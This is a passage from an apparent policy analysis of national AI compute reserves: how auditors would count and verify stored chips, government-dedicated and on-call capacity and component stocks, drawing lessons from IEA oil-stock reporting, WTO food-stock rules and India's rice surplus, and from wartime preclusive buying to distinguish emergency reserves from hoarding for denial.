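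These methods make a count more discreet but are less useful in a search. An inspector can verify a list of serial numbers without learning what the chips are for. But to confirm that a locked building on a military base contains no chips, an inspector has to go in and will see whatever else is there. South Africa could open all its sites because it had already dismantled its weapons and wanted the world to know. A government that is still adding to its stock of chips, and treats the size of that stock as a military secret, would give up much more by doing the same.

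## What a compute reserve is

A compute reserve is the part of a country's AI compute and hardware that its government has set aside for an emergency or a shortage. People use the term for four different things: chips in storage, computers that run only government work, private computers that the government may call on in a crisis, and stocks of parts such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An auditor has to count something different for each.

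### Chips in storage

Stored chips are the easiest to audit, because inspectors can seal them between visits. But a country can store far more chips than it has the power and cooling to run, so the auditor should also record which sites could power and run them in an emergency.

People sometimes call a purchase a stockpile even when the buyer plans to use the chips immediately. In February 2025 South Korea's acting president, Choi Sang-mok, said the country would secure 10,000 high-performance GPUs within the year. Lim (2025), in *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs*, compared the plan to government stores of fuel and food. Choi argued that competition in AI had moved from companies to countries and that South Korea had to keep up. The government hoped to get Nvidia's H100s and H200s through a public-private partnership, and it planned to speed up a national AI computing centre due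 to open in 2027. An auditor would expect to find such chips running in racks, and would have no reason to call them a reserve unless some rule let the government take them over in an emergency.

### Computers that work only for the government

American intelligence agencies want their own computing capacity. In May 2026 officials disclosed that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy them advanced chips, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agencies run most of their classified AI models on Amazon's cloud, in data centres physically separate from commercial ones. They were short of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which combine Blackwell GPUs with a general-purpose processor and need liquid cooling and a lot of power. The shortage kept the CIA and the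 National Security Agency (NSA) from using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. It was partly the agencies' own fault, because they had budgeted too little for suitable buildings in earlier years.

Megaspeed's orders imply a price of about $3.45 million for what was probably a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. At that price, the $9 billion would buy about 188,000 chips, or 430,000 to 470,000 H100e, a little over 2 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The agencies would get fewer, perhaps far fewer, because part of the money is for buildings, power and cooling.

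Congress has handled the request mostly in secret. In July the House intelligence committee approved a bill that would significantly raise spending on access to leading AI models, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, which does not mention the $9 billion. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the administration's total request for national intelligence, $81.9 billion, and leaves the details to a classified annex. The administration had published that total on 21 April, a month before the news about the chips, so it may or may not include the $9 billion. If it does not, the $9 billion would be a large addition to a programme that received $78.1 billion from Congress for 2026, $4.8 billion more than the year before,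 according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*.

Those two committees authorise spending, and a separate appropriations bill provides the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version, still a draft in mid-November, would give the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies nearly $1.1 trillion together (*Defense, 2027*, 2026), so $9 billion would be less than 1 percent of it. The administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner. Even if they had all the money, the agencies would have faced a long wait, because Amazon and the other providers can't quickly convert ordinary data centres for classified work.

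For capacity of this kind, an auditor would count the chips that serve only the government, whoever owns them, and check that the contract bars other customers from using them. Epoch's ownership data would probably list most of the intelligence agencies' chips under Amazon. Checking where those chips are would be difficult because the signal-delay test needs a network connection, and the agencies design their classified networks never to connect to the public internet. An inspector would have to visit the sites.

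### Private computers on call

A government can also arrange in advance to borrow other organizations' computers. The American model is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, in which government laboratories, universities and companies pooled computing time for research on the virus. It began in March 2020 and within a week had a working system for allocating time, largely because it used the National Science Foundation's procedures for reviewing proposals. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint for a permanent version, reports that the consortium had grown to 43 members with more than 600 petaflops (600 million billion operations a second). It had reviewed over 180 proposals and supported more than 100 projects, ranging from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies.

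Even that total depends on the number format, which the blueprint does not give. If the 600 petaflops were measured at 16 bits, they would equal only about 600 H100s. But operators usually rate scientific supercomputers at 64 bits, at which an H100 performs about 34 trillion operations a second, so the consortium probably had the equivalent of about 18,000 H100s.

The consortium's computers already had other users, whose projects had to wait. Staff took on heavy extra workloads. Because the members had no formal agreements about intellectual property, they could support only open, publishable research, which ruled out much private work on treatments. The Council concluded that a country needs contracts and procedures in place before a crisis, and that it needs experts, software and data as well as computers.

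The Council's blueprint compares the proposed reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, the commercial aircraft that the US military can call on in a crisis, and to the merchant marine. A programme office would write the rules for activating and ending an emergency, sign agreements with operators, and hold at least one exercise a year. The office would cost about $2 million a year, and a software platform to link the machines another $2 million. The machines would be by far the largest expense. Based on agencies' experience, the Council thought that 20 percent extra capacity would be needed to be sure of enough in an emergency, so each agency's computing budget would rise by about a fifth. It left the details to a future group of agencies.

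Suppose an agency has a 10,000 H100e computer and accepts a programme's money to expand it by 20 percent, to 12,000 H100e. The agency normally uses the extra 2,000 for its own work, but in an emergency it must give up, say, half of the whole machine. An auditor would put the reserve at 2,000 H100e if she counts what the programme paid for, 6,000 if she counts what the agency promised, and zero if she counts only idle chips.

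The amount of compute an operator has promised is the most useful figure for an auditor, provided that she also records how much notice the operator needs and how the last exercise went. She should add up all the operator's promises, because a cloud company could pledge the same 6,000 H100e to a health agency and a defence ministry. The operator's own declaration will already include these chips, so adding the reserve to the national total would count them twice.

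A promise of computing power can fail when the government needs it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, was one of only seven respondents to a White House request for comments on the reserve idea. It warned that an emergency might disable some of the reserve's computers, and it argued that operators should not be allowed to opt out if their machines matched a need. An auditor would therefore want to read any clauses that let operators opt out.

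### Memory and other parts

The best-documented stock of parts belongs to a company, Huawei. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign logic wafers and HBM in 2024 and 2025. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei used much of the stock for that year's production, and Epoch projects that the rest will run out in 2026. The remaining stock, with memory smuggled during 2025, could support about 430,000 more 910Cs. At 128 gigabytes each, those chips would contain about 55 million gigabytes of memory.

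Those chips would equal about 350,000 H100e by rated speed, or two-fifths of the computing power that Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. A count of finished chips at the start of the year would have missed all of them. Epoch inferred the size of the stock from production and supply figures, so its estimate could be far off.

An auditor of parts has to work out how many chips they could make:

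chips possible = the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory ÷ memory per chip)

A 910C needs two logic dies and 128 gigabytes of memory, so 430,000 of them need 860,000 dies as well as that memory. If Huawei had only 500,000 dies, it could make 250,000 chips, with 23 million gigabytes of memory left over. Packaging failures would reduce the number of chips further. When the factory uses the parts, the auditor has to remove them from one ledger and add the finished chips to another, or she will count the same computing power twice.

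An auditor also needs to know the exact type of memory, because a declaration in gigabytes alone would not show which chips the memory suits. Most of Huawei's stock of Samsung memory was HBM2E, an older generation that does not suit the company's newer Ascend 950DT, so Huawei had a reason to use it while still making the 910C.

Cheap, ordinary chips stay useful much longer. *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group* (Newkirk, 2025) proposed that the US government stockpile the simple components that control power and motors in cars and other equipment. Many of these gain nothing from newer manufacturing methods, so old stock is about as good as new. But they are hard to substitute, because a controller with 12 pins doesn't fit a board built for eight. Newkirk wanted manufacturers to agree on standard designs first, after which the government would commit to buying them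 for five years or more. He suggested adding high-capacity memory to the reserve later, which would bring back the problem Huawei had with HBM2E.

### OpenAI's comparison with oil

Newkirk's model was the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the crude oil that the US government keeps for supply crises. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), made the same comparison, while acknowledging differences from oil, in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 26 May 2026. He argued for "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and skilled operators that the government could use to run the most advanced models. He wanted this capacity to be "dedicated, secure, refreshable" and under government control, and said that one round of funding would not be enough. He did not specify a size or budget, or mention the 2021 blueprint.

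OpenAI had a direct commercial interest, because it sells models to the government and the agencies could not run its newest ones on their classified networks without the chips that Lehane wanted Congress to provide. Its rival Anthropic was in a better position, because its Mythos model could also run on the previous generation of chips and the White House had authorised the NSA to keep using an Anthropic model. Lehane sent his letter four days after the Times published its report, and cited that report in it. The shortage was real, since officials had described it to reporters themselves. But the letter defines the government's need as the ability to run leading models, and a reserve built to that definition would make the government a lasting customer of OpenAI.

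The comparison with oil is weakest on storage, because unused computing time, unlike unused oil, cannot be saved for later. If 10,000 chips sit in a warehouse for a year, their owner loses 87.6 million chip-hours that cannot be recovered in a later emergency.

If chip deliveries stop, a country's installed chips keep running, whereas a halt in oil deliveries soon stops cars and factories. The country loses only growth and replacements for chips that fail, and a modest store of spare chips would help with the failures. Parts such as HBM are more like oil, because a factory uses them up and has to stop when they run out.

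### How fast a reserve shrinks

Oil also keeps its value relative to the rest of the world's supply, because world oil production changes slowly. The world's stock of AI compute has been multiplying every year. If a reserve starts as a share *s* of the world's compute and the world's total grows by a factor *g* each year, its share after *t* years is

s ÷ gᵗ

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The table shows how a fixed reserve's share of the world's compute would fall from 1 percent at each rate.

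| Age of the reserve | World grows 3.3 times a year | World grows 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 0.30% | 0.38% |
| 2 years | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| 3 years | 0.03% | 0.06% |

The slower rate is probably the better guide to the next few years. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at the current pace, the total will eventually grow at about the same rate. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive. Even at 2.5-fold growth a year, a fixed reserve would lose 84 percent of its share of the total in two years.

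South Korea's share of the world's compute would also have fallen even as its GPU count grew. The country had about 2,000 H100s at the end of 2023, according to Lim. If the world's compute grew 3.3 times a year to reach 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it was about 1.8 million at the end of 2023, and South Korea's H100s were about 0.11 percent of that. The 10,000 GPUs that Choi promised would have increased the count sixfold to 12,000, but that is only 0.06 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

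Keeping a constant share of the world's compute is expensive. One percent of the total at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100e, or 80,000 B300s, which would cost $3.2 billion at Epoch's rough price of $40,000 each. If the total grows 2.6-fold each year, a government has to add 320,000 H100e in 2026, for $5.1 billion, and 832,000 in 2027. Newer chips should provide more compute for the money, but the bill would still rise steeply. These figures cover only the chips.

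A share of the world's compute is the right measure for a government that wants to keep up with rivals, but for many emergencies it exaggerates how much a reserve's usefulness has fallen. A hurricane forecast that needed 1,000 chips in 2024 still needs about 1,000 of the same chips in 2026, however many chips other countries have bought since. But new AI models may not run on old hardware at all. In May 2026, the intelligence agencies had working chips but could not use the newest ChatGPT, although the older chips could run Mythos less efficiently.

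How quickly a stored chip ages also depends on what the holder could buy instead. An American company can replace an H100 with a B300, which has 2.5 times its computing power. Huawei's Ascend 950, the newest Chinese alternative, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, and the older 910C has about four-fifths. For a Chinese company that expects to lose access to Nvidia, a stored H100 is therefore still better, by rated speed, than anything it could buy from Huawei in 2026. Such a company has more reason than an American one to store chips, though it loses the computing they could have done in the meantime.

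### Using and replacing the reserve

A government that can buy new chips will get the most from its reserve if it runs the chips every day and replaces them regularly. Under the 2021 blueprint, the extra 20 percent would do ordinary work between emergencies. Lehane asks for capacity that the government can refresh, and he cites Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as a success. Because Venado was already there, researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model on it for national security work when the model became available.

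Such a reserve looks like any other data centre, with chips and cooling running all day and users submitting ordinary jobs. An inspector could confirm every serial number and find nothing that marked the machine as a reserve. She would have to rely on documents, such as the rule defining when an emergency starts, the contract obliging other users to stop, and records of how long the handover took in the last exercise. If those documents were secret, she could not distinguish the reserve from any other busy government computer. A government could also write the documents later and call an existing data centre a reserve.

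Regular replacement gives the auditor more transactions to check. If a government replaces a third of a 12,000-chip reserve every year, 4,000 chips arrive and 4,000 leave. The auditor needs evidence of where each old chip went, because a three-year-old chip can still do useful work.

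## How oil and grain stocks are made public

Governments also keep oil and grain for emergencies, and they too have to replace old stock with new. Most wealthy oil importers publish their holdings monthly in a shared format. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have to answer each other's questions about the cost and purpose of their public grain stocks.

### Ninety days of imports

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of 32 mostly wealthy countries, was founded in 1974, just after the first oil crisis. Each member must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, so net exporters such as Canada and Norway have no minimum. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, members can keep government stocks, as the United States does, set up a special agency to hold the oil, as Germany does, or require companies to hold it, as the United Kingdom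 does. Japan combines government and company stocks.

The IEA publishes each member's figure every month, using this formula:

days of cover = emergency reserves ÷ average daily net imports in the previous calendar year

Both quantities need adjusting first. The IEA takes 4 percent off crude oil for naphtha, which goes mostly into plastics, and multiplies refined products by 1.065 to get the crude needed to make them. It then takes another 10 percent off the reserves for oil that nobody could use, such as the last layer in the bottom of a tank. Here is the sum for an invented country:

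| | Barrels | Adjustment | Barrels counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net crude imports per day | 1,000,000 | × 0.96 | 960,000 |
| Net product imports per day | 100,000 | × 1.065 | 106,500 |
| Crude in storage | 80 million | × 0.96 × 0.9 | 69.1 million |
| Products in storage | 30 million | × 1.065 × 0.9 | 28.8 million |

Dividing 97.9 million by 1,066,500 gives 92 days, while the unadjusted barrels would give 100. Members may instead count only their main fuels and treat each barrel as 1.25 barrels of crude. If all 30 million barrels of products were main fuels, the same stocks would cover 96 days. Another adjustment excludes oil that a country imported to build up its reserve, so that filling the tanks doesn't raise next year's minimum.

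An IEA member may also count oil it stores abroad if the two governments have an agreement guaranteeing access in a crisis, and the IEA then leaves that oil out of the host country's figure. Companies can also buy "tickets", contracts under which they pay someone else to hold a stated amount of oil for them. The buyer counts the oil because it has the right to take delivery in a crisis, and the seller may not count it. Under a similar rule, Singapore could count the thousand chips in Johor only if Malaysia promised access, and Malaysia would have to leave them out of its own total.

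Every five years, officials from other IEA member countries review how each member holds its stocks. Since 2002, the IEA has also run regular emergency exercises that test whether governments can collect the data and agree on a release quickly.

### The release of 2026

IEA members have released oil together six times: before the Gulf War in 1991, after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, during the Libyan civil war in 2011, twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in 2026. The 2026 release is the largest. About 20 million barrels a day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which war with Iran had made too dangerous for nearly all ships. On 11 March the members agreed to release 400 million barrels, equal to 20 days of that traffic. Their governments then held more than 1.2 billion barrels, and companies held another 600 million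 under government obligation, according to Axios' *International agency announces historic oil release amid Iran war* (2026).

Each country's contribution depends on its share of the members' oil consumption. The IEA (2026) published the pledges by region and type of stock. The Americas, for example, pledged 172 million barrels from government stocks and about 24 million from other sources. Outsiders could therefore compare pledges with deliveries. Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) reports that when the G7 countries announced a release of 100 million barrels in October, JPMorgan analysts concluded that it mostly sped up deliveries already pledged in March. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that the IEA's governing board confirmed on 15 October that about 330 million barrels had gone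 out and about 100 million were still to come.

The published totals are still hard to reconcile. In October the IEA put publicly held emergency stocks at about 1.1 billion barrels, only about 100 million less than in March, although members had released 330 million. Some of the difference came from company stocks and extra production in the Americas, and the two totals may define public stocks differently. To explain the gap, an auditor would need the opening stock, receipts and removals for each category, as a nuclear inspector would.

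The release did not prevent diesel prices from reaching records in many countries by October. They might have risen further without it, but nobody can measure by how much. The IEA says its system is for short-term supply shortages, not for controlling prices.

### Countries that report less

Many large oil users are not IEA members. In 2000, energy ministers meeting in Riyadh asked for better oil data because they saw the lack of it as a cause of excessive price swings. The next year, six international bodies, including the IEA and the oil exporters' group OPEC, started what is now the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI). They sent their member countries the same questionnaire, with 42 items on oil, and now publish monthly figures for production, trade, consumption and stocks. The Asia-Pacific group APEC, one of the six, aims to collect each month's figures within a month.

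Participation is voluntary, and reporting on stocks is weak. The International Energy Forum's *IEF Global Oil Inventories* (2024) notes that official sources in countries outside the wealthy OECD group often underreport stocks, even as growth in oil demand moves to these countries.

China, the largest holder, doesn't report its oil inventories. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates changes in them from the flows of oil:

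change in stocks = production + imports − exports − oil that refineries use

The EIA's *Expanding strategic oil stocks in China support crude oil prices* (2025) reports that estimates of the change in China's stocks differ by 500,000 barrels a day on average, and by as much as 1.1 million, depending on the source used for each item in the calculation. The agency averages the estimates, which gave an increase of about 900,000 barrels a day for January to August 2025. Because the method measures changes, errors accumulate until someone can check the total. An error of 500,000 barrels a day, if it persisted for a year, would add up to about 180 million barrels, more than two-fifths of the US government's reserve.

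The total also depends on which tanks count as strategic. The EIA's *China, the United States, and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories* (2026) gives these estimates of crude oil for December 2025:

| | Government-held | Commercial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 360 million barrels | About 1 billion | Nearly 1.4 billion |
| United States | 413 million barrels | 411 million | 824 million |

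The United States held slightly more oil than China in government stocks alone. But the EIA credits China with a strategic stock of nearly 1.4 billion barrels and the United States with 413 million, because Beijing has reportedly directed its national oil companies since 2024 to add emergency oil to their commercial tanks. That judgement is reasonable, but it makes China's reserve look more than three times as large as the American one, even though the two figures cover different things. Anyone estimating China's state compute would similarly have to decide whether to count chips that private companies own and the government might direct.

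Satellite images provide a separate check on oil stocks. Many oil tanks have a roof that floats on the oil. As the tank empties, the roof sinks and the wall casts a longer shadow on it. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and the shadow is 8 metres long, the roof is 8 metres below the rim. A tank 20 metres high would then hold 12 metres of oil. If the tank is 91 metres across, a common size for large tanks, that is about 500,000 barrels.

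Collins and Hung reported in *Using Satellite Data to Crack the Great Wall of Secrecy* (2018) that the satellite firm Orbital Insight's estimates of China's crude stocks were at times in 2017 more than three times the figure from the official news agency Xinhua, a gap of potentially more than 500 million barrels. Part of the gap arose because Xinhua counted only commercial tanks. The official figures also hardly varied, although imports, which supplied two-thirds of China's crude, could change sharply from month to month.

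A government can defeat this method by putting fixed roofs on its tanks or storing the oil underground. Collins and Hung estimated that covering the 52 tanks at one Chinese reserve site would cost up to about $60 million, more than the roughly $50 million spent building the site. They expected China to leave most existing tanks uncovered and to hide more of its new storage, especially in caverns, which can be cheaper than tanks.

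### Whether grain data calm prices

Grain prices rose sharply twice between 2007 and 2011, and governments had poor information about how much grain other countries held. In 2011 the G20 group of large economies set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) to collect and publish figures on supply, demand and stocks of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Its members include China, India and Russia as well as Western countries.

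The case for AMIS is that traders who can't see stocks may panic over a bad harvest that stored grain could cover. Brockhaus and Kalkuhl (2014) modelled this and found that uncertainty about supply and demand sets an upper limit on how much prices can swing. Better data would lower that limit but might not steady prices, which may already be swinging less than the limit allows. They judged, twelve years ago, that AMIS had achieved little because countries were reluctant to share data and private firms, which own much of the grain, were largely left out.

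In work for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Balcombe studied 19 internationally traded farm products and found strong evidence that the size of stocks influences price volatility. But large stocks can cushion a shortage whether or not anyone publishes their size, so this finding is little evidence of the value of publication. The host countries of a 2008 energy ministers' meeting declared that timely data on oil stocks would dampen price swings, but this political statement was not based on a test.

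Attempts to manage prices directly have a worse record. According to *Food and feed markets revisit the question of stability*, an AMIS analysis in Feed Planet Magazine, governments made nearly 40 international commodity agreements in the twentieth century. Many used stocks and production quotas, and most had limited and temporary results. Publishing figures is a more modest aim and doesn't require governments to agree on a price.

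### The WTO's conditions for food stocks

The WTO regulates public food stocks because a government that buys grain at high prices encourages farmers to grow more, and may then sell the surplus cheaply and hurt farmers elsewhere. *Public Stocks at the WTO* (Manduna and Murphy, 2024) presents the argument in favour of such stocks, which is that higher and steadier prices can encourage investment in farming, especially in remote areas with poor storage and transport.

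Under the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture, a government can spend as much as it likes on food stocks if it meets three conditions, which CUTS Geneva (2023) sets out:

- the size of the stock follows targets fixed in advance, which relate only to food security
- the accounts for buying and selling the stock are open
- the government buys at current market prices and sells at no less than the domestic market price for the same product and quality

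Developing countries may instead buy at a price that the government sets, but they have to count the difference between that price and a reference price as farm support. Most of them may give support worth up to 10 percent of a crop's value. The calculation is:

support = (government price − reference price) × quantity eligible for the government price

The agreement fixes the reference price at the average for 1986 to 1988, so inflation alone can push a country over its limit. Suppose the reference price is $200 a tonne, the government buys at the market price of $300, and 10 million tonnes qualify. The support comes to $1 billion, although farmers received no more than the market price. If the whole crop is 25 million tonnes, worth $7.5 billion, the country has exceeded its limit of $750 million.

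Developing countries have long wanted to change this rule. In Bali in 2013, WTO members temporarily agreed not to bring legal cases against developing countries' existing stock programmes for exceeding the limit, as long as those countries report on them. IISD's *Procuring Food Stocks Under World Trade Organization Farm Subsidy Rules* (2021) reviews the proposals for a permanent solution. Business Standard's *WTO ministerial in Cameroon may discuss agriculture, ecommerce moratorium* reports that India is still asking for one, while the Cairns Group of farm exporters, which includes Australia and Brazil, objects that public stocks distort markets.

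### India's rice

India's stock is the main subject of the dispute. The Food Corporation of India, a state company, buys rice from farmers at a minimum price that the government sets. On 1 July 2026 the government held 40.3 million tonnes of rice, nearly three times its target of 13.5 million for that time of year, according to NDTV Profit's *FCI Allocates 23-Lakh-Tonne Rice For Ethanol; Govt Flags 2 Diversion Cases* (2026). Holding the rice stock cost about 102 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) in the financial year 2024–25.

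The government has been selling part of the surplus to distilleries, which make ethanol to blend with petrol. Between June 2025 and June 2026 it supplied 6.35 million tonnes of rice at about 40 percent less than it paid, according to Hindustan Times' *FCI sold rice to ethanol plants below acquisition cost, Rajya Sabha told* (2026). At the average purchase cost, that is a loss of roughly 90 to 100 billion rupees, or about $1 billion, before storage and transport. The government says this is not a subsidy because it sells the rice at a price fixed under an official scheme.

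In September the United States told the WTO that India's rice stock had grown beyond its food needs. In November, according to ABP Live's Hindi report *सरकारी चावल से बन रहे इथेनॉल पर WTO की नजर*, Canada asked how much rice had gone to distilleries since 2020–21, at what prices, and whether the government considers distillers' future demand when deciding how much to buy. It also asked how India reports the support involved.

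Most of the material for these questions came from figures on stocks, targets, prices and carrying costs that Indian ministers had given parliament. The figures do not settle the case, because a sale at 40 percent below cost breaks the WTO condition only if the price was also below the market price for rice of that quality. The government says the sales do not threaten food security, and it suspended them in 2023, when a poor monsoon damaged the harvest. But the stock now serves fuel policy too. Hindustan Times' *How FCI rice is driving govt’s ethanol push* (2026) reports that the government has since required distilleries to make at least 40 percent of the grain ethanol they offer from state rice.

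India's records also show where grain can be diverted after it leaves the warehouse. Officials found two distilleries where rice meant for ethanol had allegedly been diverted, and the Food Corporation stopped supplying them.

Other governments also recalculate India's farm support. In September Australia used India's official prices to estimate its support for sugar cane at $17.7 billion in 2024–25, according to ETV Bharat's *Australia Seeks Clarifications From India On Sugarcane, Sugar Policies* (2026). That is far above the limit of 10 percent of the crop's value. Sugar cane is not held as a public stock, but a similar calculation applies to rice.

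WTO members put such questions to each other in the Committee on Agriculture. They submitted 191 for its meeting of 24 to 26 November 2026, and the secretariat circulated them two weeks in advance. One member complained that almost a third of the questions from the previous meeting had gone unanswered, according to the WTO's *Members review trade trends for farm products, agricultural policies, discuss food security* (2026). Members can take a dispute further by bringing a legal case, but the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges.

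### What carries over to AI chips

Oil reporting works largely because everyone measures in barrels and uses the same conversion factors, which can stay fixed for years. Conversion rates between chips depend on the workload, so a common reporting format would have to list the number of each chip model. Countries should avoid writing a fixed benchmark into an agreement, since the WTO's reference price has been out of date for decades and a limit such as 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) would become outdated much faster.

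Days of import cover make sense for oil because countries burn it. For installed chips, the closest equivalent is a store of spares. If 5 percent of a country's 100,000 chips failed each year, it would need about 1,230 spares to last 90 days. Days of cover work better for high-bandwidth memory and other parts. Epoch estimated that Huawei's remaining stock of parts was enough for two-fifths of the computing power it expected the company to produce in 2026, which is about 146 days of production.

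Monthly reporting is feasible for chips, and American sellers already have to file monthly reports on some shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil. It is also more necessary for chips than for oil, because the stock grows faster. The US oil reserve grew by less than 1 percent between December 2025 and March 2026. The world's AI compute has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, or about 8 percent a month, and at that pace a figure three months old would be about 21 percent too low.

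Publishing national chip totals would be harder than publishing oil stocks, because a few companies own most chips. In a country where one cloud company has nearly all of them, the national total would reveal that company's holding to its competitors. Governments could give exact figures to an international secretariat and publish only a range.

Of the features of oil and grain reporting, an agreed purpose is the least likely to carry over to compute. When IEA members release oil, prices fall for other importers too, so they share an interest in knowing that everyone holds enough. The United States restricts chip sales to China because it wants China to have less compute, and neither government would want to release chips that the other could buy. Allies could agree on a reserve for shortages, and the rules for oil and grain would then also help in judging what a stock is for. Even rivals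 might support better data on orders and inventories, since chipmakers have been slow to build factories partly because buyers once ordered the same chips twice.

A reviewing body would be the easiest feature to copy, although none exists for chips. A committee like the WTO's needs only a duty to report, a deadline for questions and a secretariat to publish the answers. Governments could also be encouraged to report by giving those that do some legal protection, as the Bali agreement does. The American rule of November 2026 similarly waives the licence for some sellers that report monthly. Reviews would have to be more frequent than the IEA's, because at the current pace the world's compute would grow more than a hundredfold in five years.

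Neither the IEA nor the WTO relies on inspectors to measure stocks, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Oil is so bulky that outsiders can make up for much of this lack of inspection. At the 2025 price of about $68 a barrel, $3.2 billion buys 47 million barrels, enough to fill nearly 60 tanks of the size described above. The oil also arrives in tankers that anyone can track. The same money would buy about 80,000 B300 chips, whose 10,000 servers could fit in a single large warehouse.

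## Telling a reserve from hoarding meant to deny access

Suppose an inspector enters such a warehouse and finds all 80,000 B300s, with the right serial numbers. She knows how large the stock is, but not whether the government bought it to keep hospitals and laboratories running in a shortage or to keep the chips from another country. To say that a stock "denies access" can mean three things:

- Denial by purpose: the holder bought the chips because others would then lack them.
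- Denial by effect: others have fewer chips than they would otherwise have had, whatever the holder's reason.
- Denial by function: the stock's size, contracts and rules suit it to keeping chips from others and not to relieving a shortage.

Strictly speaking, hoarding for denial means accumulating a stock to deny others access, but a stock can meet one definition of hoarding without meeting the others.

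| Case | Purpose | Effect | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on a rival | Yes | Yes | There is no stock to judge |
| An emergency reserve bought during a shortage, with a binding release rule | No | Yes | No |
| An emergency reserve that nobody has any duty to release | No | Yes, if bought in a shortage | Yes |
| A purchase meant to starve a rival, which finds another supplier | Yes | No | Yes |

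Export controls deny access without adding to a reserve. The November 2026 limits on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies reduced China's access to compute without adding chips to American stocks. So did the end of Nvidia's H200 shipments to China, which the company also left out of its sales forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026).

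A reserve built with no wish to deny chips to anyone can still leave others short. CNAS points out that long contracts have locked up much of the factory capacity for logic dies and memory, so buyers cannot get more at any price. If a health ministry orders 10,000 chips in such a market, another buyer has to wait longer for the same number.

Hoarding to deny access has a well-documented precedent in the Second World War, when the United States and Britain bought goods in neutral countries so that Germany could not, a practice called preclusive buying. The Foreign Economic Administration (1944), the American agency in charge, told Congress that it had bought Swedish ball bearings, tungsten that Germany needed for armour-piercing ammunition, and woollen rags, to leave German soldiers without winter clothing. Turkey had agreed to sell Germany 90,000 tons of chrome ore in 1943, but Germany received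 only 47,000. The agency was reporting on its own success, and it attributed the shortfall to preclusive buying "and other allied activities", so the effect of the buying alone is unclear.

The chrome also shows that one purchase can have two purposes. The United States needed the ore to make steel because it had lost a source when Japan took the Philippines. Ore in Allied warehouses could supply Allied steelworks, and storing it there also kept it from Germany.

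### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could argue that no audit will ever separate a reserve from a hoard:

1. Auditors observe quantities, places, contracts and use.
2. The same observations fit a reserve and a hoard equally well.
3. Therefore auditors cannot establish which of the two a stock is.

The claim about what auditors observe is right for inspectors who check hardware and serial numbers in person. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors visit a suspected site to confirm whether it has AI chips and how many. That is enough for a treaty that limits the number of chips regardless of what their owner intends to do with them.

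Auditors can also look for the purpose of a purchase by reading files and interviewing officials. The Foreign Economic Administration told Congress that it had directed the purchase of about $800 million of foreign materials in a year for American use. That figure left out preclusive purchases, which were made to keep materials from the enemy. Anyone with the agency's ledgers could have seen why it made each purchase. It could be open about this because the United States was at war with Germany. A government hoarding chips to deny them to a trading partner would classify the files and wouldn't show them to the partner's inspectors. Purchasing records are therefore useful mainly to a country's own audit office, or to a court or parliamentary committee that can demand them, because most foreign inspectors won't see them. The records can also mislead, because officials write justifications to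 win budgets, and several ministries may back the same purchase for different reasons.

Almost anything an inspector sees could occur in either a reserve or a hoard, but it is still evidence of the holder's purpose if it is more likely in one than in the other. If a feature is four times as common in hoards as in reserves, finding it should multiply the odds of a hoard by four.

Wartime analysts drew conclusions of this kind from trade records alone. They noticed that a neutral European country was importing enough manicure products in a single month to meet its normal demand for several years. The products contained nitrocellulose, which Germany could use in war production, and the Allies cut off the supply. The importers were buying for a concealed customer rather than hoarding, but the quantity still exposed their purpose. The inference worked because demand for nail varnish is small and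 steady, unlike demand for AI chips.

#### Forts and missiles

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis examined the military version of this problem, asking when a state can tell whether another's weapons are for attack or defence. When states cannot tell, a country that arms purely for protection alarms its neighbours, who arm in response, and everyone ends up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. When states can tell, peaceful ones can recognise each other, and they get some warning when an aggressor starts to build weapons for an attack.

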